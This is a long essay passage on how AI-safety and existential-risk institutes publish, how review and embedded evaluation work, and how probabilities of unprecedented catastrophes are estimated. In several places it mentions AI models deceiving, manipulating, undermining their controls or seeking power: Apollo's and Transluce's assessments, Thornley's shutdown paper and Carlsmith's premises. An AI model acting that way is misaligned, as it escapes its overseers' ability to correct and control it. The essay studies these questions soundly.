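This is a good record for an institute that studied such speculative questions, but the list makes GPI look slightly better than it should because it includes work by affiliates and by outsiders who had contributed to the working paper series. Only 57 of the 82 journal articles have an author whom GPI marks as staff, which is about eight a year. The list also understates how much journals would eventually accept. Twelve of the 16 items without a venue are psychology papers from 2025, the year GPI closed, and may still be going through the journals.

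FHI published 40 journal papers in its first 20 months or so, about 24 a year, and Sandberg counts another 32 in preparation. On these figures, FHI published in journals at three times GPI's rate with a smaller staff. This doesn't mean its work got three times the scrutiny, because FHI did its own counting and a "journal paper" can be anything from a short invited commentary to an article that took years to pass peer review. GPI's list includes papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Mind*, which are among the hardest philosophy journals to get into.

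Counting papers also doesn't show which ones matter most. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* is probably GPI's most influential paper. It argues that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. It circulated as a working paper and was shaping the debate by 2021. GPI lists no journal version, only a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 Oxford University Press volume that Greaves edited with two colleagues. University presses send books to reviewers, and one of her fellow editors, David Thorstad, is a leading critic of the view. Still, GPI's central paper reached print by an easier route than many of the papers that respond to it.

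At the other extreme, METR publishes mainly on its own website. The hidden citation data on its report pages, which reference managers can copy, lists "METR Blog" as the journal title, so a blog post can look like a journal article in a bibliography. MIRI has published much of its work as technical reports and as posts on forums such as LessWrong. Judging institutes by journal articles alone would place METR far below FHI, although METR's randomised trial with software developers tested its claim more directly than most of FHI's philosophy could test its own.

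### The complaint about unreviewed sources

Thorstad, who now teaches at Vanderbilt University, spent three years at GPI under a contract that required him to give half his time to longtermism, and he spent much of that time arguing against longtermists. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he complains that early discussions of AI safety on internet forums have "infiltrated" academic and public debate about the ethics of AI. Universities can't match the money and media attention behind those discussions, he says, so academics struggle to get back to their own methods and questions. He admires effective altruists' work on poverty because it is based on evidence, but he thinks their most speculative ideas about the future lack that kind of evidence.

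A chain of citations can make a number look better established than it is. Someone suggests the number in a forum post, a report uses it as a premise, a journal article cites the report, and a government paper cites the article. The article's reviewers may have checked only what its author did with the number. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about AI research as a whole in *Rigor in AI*. They argue that when a community mostly cites itself, readers find it hard to trace where its central claims came from. They wrote partly in response to what they call "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings". They don't name any institute, and they give at least as much attention to careless work on existing systems, such as attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces.

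Thorstad's claim about influence is harder to assess than his claim about evidence. He says that lobbying over existential risk provoked a backlash that also defeated rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. He cites a failed bill in California, but a bill can fail for many reasons. Pierson objected that academic job advertisements in AI ethics show plenty of interest in risks that are not existential. (She and Gibert disclose that an effective altruist grant helped start the podcast.) Thorstad makes his case more carefully in *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *Philosophical Studies*, where referees could demand support for each step. He also writes a blog, *Reflective Altruism*, so he presumably doesn't object to unreviewed writing as such. Unreviewed writing becomes a problem when people rely on it as if someone had checked it.

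### What the institutes can say in reply

Their simplest reply is that peer review is slow. METR staff finished a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models on 29 October 2026 and published it a week later. A journal might have taken a year, and by then the estimate would have described models that nobody used any more. Academics also release work before peer review. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked in a programme connected with FHI, released a working paper estimating that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation, more than three years before a journal published it. Sandberg calls the figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)", though waiting for peer review would have delayed the misunderstanding and might not have prevented it.

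Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to skip review altogether. It is not a reason to do either with a philosophical argument that will be just as good or bad in five years.

Institutes also point to open comment as a check on their work. Anyone can answer a forum post, often within hours, and the reply stays attached to the original. This works well when commenters have their own data, like the astronomers who corrected the 1998 asteroid alarm in a day. It works less well for testing basic assumptions, because people who think the whole subject is absurd rarely read LessWrong.

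Commissioned review deals with that problem better. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and he and his colleagues published comments from outside reviewers, including Thorstad and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, while Thorstad put it below one in a million. A journal would have reduced such reviews to a decision to accept or reject, and outsiders would not have learned how far apart the reviewers were. However, in commissioned review the organisation chooses its own critics. Thorstad's inclusion suggests that Open Philanthropy chose honestly, but a less scrupulous institute could invite only friends and present their comments as the same kind of review.

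The last reply is that peer review is not very good. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each accepted about 22.5% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed about

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35%.

The committees did only slightly better than chance. One committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also seldom rerun an experiment or check the raw data.

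Philosophy referees mostly judge whether an argument is interesting and coherent. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published Thorstad's attack on the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself and a paper by his GPI colleague Elliott Thornley on how to build advanced AI agents that let people switch them off. Readers can't learn from the journal's approval how much danger to expect from such machines, but it does show that somebody with no stake in the institute read each paper closely. Readers can't assume that about most working papers.

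Readers can judge a review better if they know who the reviewers were, who chose them, whether any of them disagreed, and whether their comments are public. A report with two hostile published reviews has had better scrutiny than an article if readers know only that two anonymous reviewers approved the article.

### A proposed code for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in ways that stay compatible with human values, even when the systems become very capable. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research needs stricter rules than other AI research. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something. Alignment researchers often have to show that it won't do something, even under attack and even if it behaves differently when it detects a test. A success rate of 99.9% is impressive evidence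 that a system can do a task, but the remaining 0.1% matters most when researchers need to rule out a behavior.

Navaie proposes eight principles:

1. Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous information.
2. Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
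4. Get at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim.
5. Maintain datasets and models so that other people can use them.
6. Publish critics' reports alongside the main paper, and reward people who find flaws.
7. Keep a running list of what is still uncertain, with numbers where possible.
8. Label conjecture as conjecture.

A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, choosing the lower score when in doubt. When coders applied the scheme to eight alignment papers, their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. So different people can apply the rules similarly, but that doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right.

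Navaie also looked at ten alignment papers to see how common good practice is. Nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one released enough material to count as transparent. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie concludes that independent checking "cannot be common".

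That goes too far. One person coded all ten papers, so Navaie's own result hasn't had the independent check he asks for, although he plans a larger study with a second coder. The measure is also unfair to new papers, because replications usually come after publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. The count shows that the authors didn't arrange outside checks beforehand. To find out whether anyone checked the claims later, someone would have to search for papers that cite these ten.

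Navaie's code is only a proposal, and he recognises that a laboratory which adopts it alone will publish more slowly than its rivals. The code's eighth principle would suit the institutes in this field best, because it takes almost no effort and would make chains of citations much easier to follow. Hostile replication suits them worst. Nobody can replicate a philosophical argument or a forecast for 2070, so these need published critiques instead.

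### Who can stop a result

An academic can send a rejected paper to another journal or post it online. Many universities let a company that sponsors research delay a paper while the company applies for a patent, but don't let it suppress the paper. Groups that test unreleased AI models are in a weaker position, because the company that built the model can refuse them access, so they have to negotiate with it.

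METR's terms with Anthropic changed during 2026. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

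On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a different arrangement, in which a METR team would get access much like an employee's and publish its own assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the technology journalist Boero (2026) stressed that the company could no longer veto METR's findings. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

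In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, with free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

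Readers can still learn from what remained. METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate doubled, Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But the 80% is a judgement based partly on evidence outsiders can't see, so they have to trust METR or set the figure aside.

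A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Navaie's code allows information to be withheld, but says there should be a list of what is missing, a reason, some means of access, and a condition for reviewing the decision. White gives a reason but offers the MPs no access, and on a condition for review she says only that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off.

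METR had nothing removed under a contract that allowed a veto, while Anthropic removed much more from a later report on a more sensitive subject. Readers should consider what a company removed as well as what it had the right to remove.

Some critics think METR could not be a real check under any such terms. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. His objection about authority is fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks,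 but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The social ties are a weaker reason to doubt any particular finding, especially one as critical as METR's October review.

OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has a limited task. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo also won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*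 (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

Critics soon complained that the groups would see too little. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. He also pointed out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, which these terms did not provide.

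In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported other researchers' warnings that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the original agreement.

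A company that controls what evaluators see has little need to censor their reports. An eventual report from Apollo that it found no sabotage would mean much less if Apollo had seen one part of one model's training than if it had seen all of it. Readers know to ask how much it saw because Apollo had secured the right to disclose the limits on its access. When an evaluator's report doesn't state its terms of access, a reader should assume they were restrictive.

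### Research and campaigning

Think tanks had this problem well before AI became a common worry. A 2011 essay from the Hudson Institute, itself a think tank, warned that as think tanks become more political, they risk becoming more conventional and less valuable, and ending up in an "intellectual echo chamber".

FHI's founders wanted some influence too. Sandberg describes the institute's approach as favouring "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". The Oxford Martin School encouraged this by asking researchers how their work could change the world. Campaigning only after reaching a conclusion should in principle protect the research, but an institute that has campaigned for ten years will find it awkward to publish evidence against its own position.

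FLI's campaigns are the best known in the field. Its open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A footnote cited twelve works to support its claim that AI could pose profound risks to humanity. They included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book by FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, and a paper on the harms of large language models that Timnit Gebru had co-written. Gebru and her co-authors publicly objected that the letter distracted from the harms existing systems were already doing. Their paper had been peer-reviewed, but a reader could still wrongly take the footnote to mean that they agreed with the letter. In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

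FLI also publishes an index in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on safety. An organisation that wants to stop those companies has a reason to prefer low grades, so the panel is a sensible safeguard. As with SaferAI's ratings, readers can check the evidence behind each grade.

The Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and builds widely used tests of AI models, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone can check that decision, but whether it makes the company unsafe depends on the standard of safety used and on whether any rival would meet it. The Center's co-founder Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI, a rival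 of Anthropic, so readers have reason to ask how xAI would fare by the same standard.

The signatures add less than they seem to. By the Center's count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. Some signers want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up, so they can't all have had the same reasons, and few can have seen Anthropic's internal records. METR had seen Anthropic's internal risk report when it published its review a month earlier. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

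## Testing arguments and probabilities about events without precedent

Outside reviewers can do little to test an argument if they can't follow its steps, and in this field the last step is often a probability for an event that has never happened. Authors estimate these probabilities in four main ways: working out which levels of risk humanity's survival so far rules out, calculating from physics or another science that a disaster is very unlikely, multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises, or asking experts. Each method has its typical mistakes, so it helps to know which one an author used.

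### What survival so far rules out

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot estimate its extinction rate by counting past cases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked instead which extinction rates would make our long survival surprising. They considered only natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but their method also covers natural causes nobody has thought of yet.

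If the chance of extinction is a constant μ each year, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−μt). Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is

exp(−200,000 ÷ 87,000) = exp(−2.3) ≈ 10%.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses the fact that Homo sapiens has survived for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk were roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. The paper concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

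The 10% is the chance of surviving if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high. To estimate the second chance, a reader must start with a view of how likely that rate is. Someone who began by thinking a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate near zero were equally likely would end up giving the higher rate odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Someone with good reasons to expect danger would end up with a higher probability.

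Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives a stricter bound, 1 in 870,000. This bound is less informative about our own species, because a genus can survive while species within it die out, as the Neanderthals did.

A harder problem is that only survivors can do the calculation. Suppose a species like ours always needs 200,000 years to develop science. Every scientist who looked back would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world was, so the long record would not be evidence of safety. This bias is an observer-selection effect, like the "anthropic shadow" that Bostrom, Sandberg and Ćirković described.

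Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this selection effect weakens the bound. In their simplest model, a species can develop science by chance at any time. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so in about 1,000 years, and their scientists would look back on a short history. Our own long history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, the effect raises the bound at most from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

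The bound fails only if an early start for science is close to impossible. The paper treats this as implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, since people who make art may still be a long way from dating fossils, but it does suggest that human development had no fixed timetable. The paper also compares the bound with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the 18 known mass extinctions of the past 541 million years. Both records are consistent with the bound, and survivorship distorts them much less.

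The most common mistake with this method is to apply the bound to dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. An annual extinction rate of 2.3 ÷ 81, or about 1 in 35, would have given humanity a 10% chance of surviving that long. By the same standard, survival since 1945 rules out only rates of extinction by nuclear war above 1 in 35 a year, which is too weak a bound to show that the risk is low. There is no such record for AI more capable than any yet built.

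Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that their assessment of man-made risks is far more speculative. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis somewhere between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, Kennedy's odds were an impression, and few years since 1945 have been as dangerous as 1962.

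Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the European Research Council helped to pay for the paper. The original version left out the Council, which an *Author Correction* (2019) added. The funding matters little for the bound itself, because anyone can recalculate it from one formula and the age of a fossil.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Recalculating the survival paper's figures turns up two slips. It says that a species facing a 1 in 10,000 risk each year has a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but exp(−20) is about 1 in 485 million. It also says that eruptions that occur once every 17,000 years exceed its limit of 6.9 in 100,000 a year, but 1 in 17,000 is only 5.9 in 100,000. Neither slip affects the conclusion, but Toby Ord, a co-author, had warned about such mistakes eleven years earlier.

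Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if this report is flawed. The total is

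10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6,

which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals, which suggests that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so it is not pessimistic to guess that one in a thousand is flawed.

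The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heat. A model may also leave something out even if the theory is right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 overlooked how lithium-7 would react, and got 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Simple mistakes are also common. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

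### Could a particle accelerator destroy the Earth?

Particle accelerators smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before two of the largest opened, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole, or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

In 1999, physicists put the chance of a strange-matter disaster at the RHIC accelerator near New York below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was

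1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3%,

more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visible disaster. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But after allowing for this effect, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original argument had indicated.

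The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN opened near Geneva in 2008, had a longer dispute. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the reassurances about black holes kept changing:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one.
- In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions.
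- In 2003, a CERN group answered that any black hole would quickly evaporate.
- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether this was true.
- In 2008, a new paper relied largely on astronomical evidence instead.

Johnson, a law professor, thinks this pattern could be a sign that people were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, and the CERN physicist John Ellis later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

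Johnson is right about the conflict of interest. His account of the shifting reasons is less convincing, because Ellis also said that the case for safety always came back to cosmic rays. Piet Hut and Martin Rees, later a co-founder of CSER, had applied that argument to accelerators in 1983. That part of the case therefore stayed much the same while the rest changed.

Ord and colleagues worked out how safe the LHC would need to be. They supposed, for illustration, that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the chance of disaster had to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in that case had to be below

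(1.5 × 10^−7) ÷ 10^−4 = 0.15%.

They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a further argument.

The answer depends mostly on P(X | not A), which nobody can measure. If that figure were one in a million instead of 0.15%, the expected deaths would drop from 1,000 to less than one. The lower figure isn't absurd, because a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a machine dangerous. It only returns people to whatever they had reason to believe without the report, and most things wrongly "proved" safe are safe anyway. The formula is good at showing that a tiny probability shouldn't be trusted, but it can't supply a better one.

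Several independent arguments give more assurance than one. The 2008 paper on the LHC argued that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they didn't keep a charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real benefit is smaller.

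The LHC has not destroyed the Earth, but this is hardly evidence for either side, because even the people who wanted more safety work thought such a disaster very unlikely.

The same formula reduces extreme confidence in disaster. Suppose someone has an argument that makes extinction 99% likely, but allows a 20% chance that the argument fails, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case. The overall probability is

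0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 ≈ 81%.

MIRI, which treats extinction as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, has as much reason to do this sum as CERN had.

### Multiplying the premises

No physical theory gives even a rough estimate of the risk from AI that could then be corrected. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead divides the question into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table show the effect of changing every probability by 0.1 in either direction, with a ceiling of 1.

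| Premise | Carlsmith | 0.1 lower | 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it dangerous but attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Some of it seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
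| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Product | 5% | 2% | 13% |

Hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.40 over 0.30 or 0.50 for a question like the third, yet these small changes make the highest answer about eight times the lowest. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high guesses for each premise, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

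In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He announced this in a note but didn't update the six original figures, so a reader can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. Raising both 0.40 estimates to 0.57 would have been enough, but so would many other changes.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises can also mislead on any subject, not just AI. People are reluctant to call anything more than about 90% likely, so an author can make almost any conclusion look doubtful by adding steps. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would look very different, and an estimate made today of what would follow may be too low. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, which is why Carlsmith would add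 a percentage point or two to his 5%.

He tried to check for such effects by merging the six premises into three, and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%. He acknowledges that this wasn't much of a test, because he already knew the longer version's result.

A better test is to ask other people. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same premises, as Carlsmith relates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, against his 65%, 40% and 95%, and put the overall risk at 1%. Those figures don't fit together. Even if the first three premises were certain, the last three would multiply to only

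0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.5%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that any individual was inconsistent. Different people are pessimistic about different steps, so multiplying a group's typical answers for each step often doesn't give its typical answer to the whole question. Readers therefore can't reliably work out a group's conclusion from its average answers to each step.

The premises are still useful because they show where people disagree. The widest gap of these last three, a factor of eight, is over whether a very costly AI disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Research on how institutions recover from large disasters could inform that question, but it's hard to know what could inform an argument over whether the overall probability is 5% or 1%. The chain of premises also shows how much news should change the estimate. If everyone agreed that the first premise had come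 true, and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5% to 8%.

All these inputs are still one person's judgement, and Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He has since moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design its AI's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

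### Asking experts

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked people due to attend to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people answered 70% or more.

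A statistician could put a margin of about six percentage points either side of that mean. The margin would reflect only chance variation in which like-minded people answered, not the much larger problem of who was there to be asked.

Suppose one researcher in ten thinks the risk is 30% and the other nine think it is 2%. Their average estimate is 4.8%. Now suppose the more worried researchers are 20 times as likely to take jobs in the field and get invited to its meetings. They will make up 69% of those attending, and the average estimate there will be 21%, although nobody has changed their mind. Inviting more people in the same way would not bring that average closer to 4.8%.

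The organisers acknowledged that most of their respondents had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who shared a set of ideas, given them influential memos to read, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading much, and that their views varied widely. Both could be right, because people who disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 70% can still share assumptions that lead nearly all of them to put it above 5%.

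The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% is not the chance that AI will kill everyone, because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and causes other than AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

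The survey is good evidence of what 59 influential people believed in early 2026, which is useful for understanding where the field will put its effort, but poor evidence of how large the risk is.

### Easy methods and better ones

These problems are common in the field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 66 sources. They found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Every source on AI did so. They then rated each method, partly on how well it uses evidence (rigour), how well it deals with uncertainty, and how easily a small research group can apply it:

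| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low |
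| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked causes, with a probability for each link. Researchers can update these probabilities as evidence arrives. Large scientific models include climate models.

The ratings are informal judgements, and how well a method is used can matter more than its rating. Beard and colleagues rate extrapolation low, but the survival bound, which is a kind of extrapolation, is more trustworthy than most surveys because its conclusion is so modest. The table still helps to explain why poor estimates are so common, since the three easiest methods are also the three least rigorous.

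Researchers can use the same simple model and still reach very different estimates. To estimate the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, two groups of researchers each multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker would get infected by the chance that the infection would escape and spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues would like to see more structured elicitation, in which experts give reasons, see one another's answers and revise their own, as in RAND's Delphi technique. This should expose bad reasoning that an average would hide, but the organisers have a lot of influence. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they at first disputed that it could ever happen. He challenged them to say what made it impossible, and asked them to imagine what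 such a disease would need to be like. In the end only one still called it impossible, and the others roughly agreed with one another.

Manheim may have helped the people he interviewed overcome a reluctance to discuss extreme events. Their refusal to be quoted, for fear of harming their reputations, suggests they were reluctant. But he may instead have pressed them into giving numbers they didn't believe. To find out which, someone would need to repeat the exercise with an interviewer who pressed equally hard in the other direction.

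The Forecasting Research Institute tried to balance the sides in 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 people who were sceptical about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried spent eight weeks on their disagreement. But nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried group consisted of specialists referred by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The groups therefore differed in training and social circles as well as in opinion.

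### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that better surveys would not solve the problem. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own good judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. In their view, we can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. They also argue that no theory connects progress in AI to disaster the way physics connects an asteroid's energy to the damage it does. They call probabilities based on personal judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers".

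Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, because such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

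The trillion depends on an odd assumption, that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. The better forecaster would lead by an average of 0.01³ ÷ 3 per question, with a variance of about 0.01⁴ ÷ 3, so the number of questions needed would be roughly

1.645² × 3 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 81,000.

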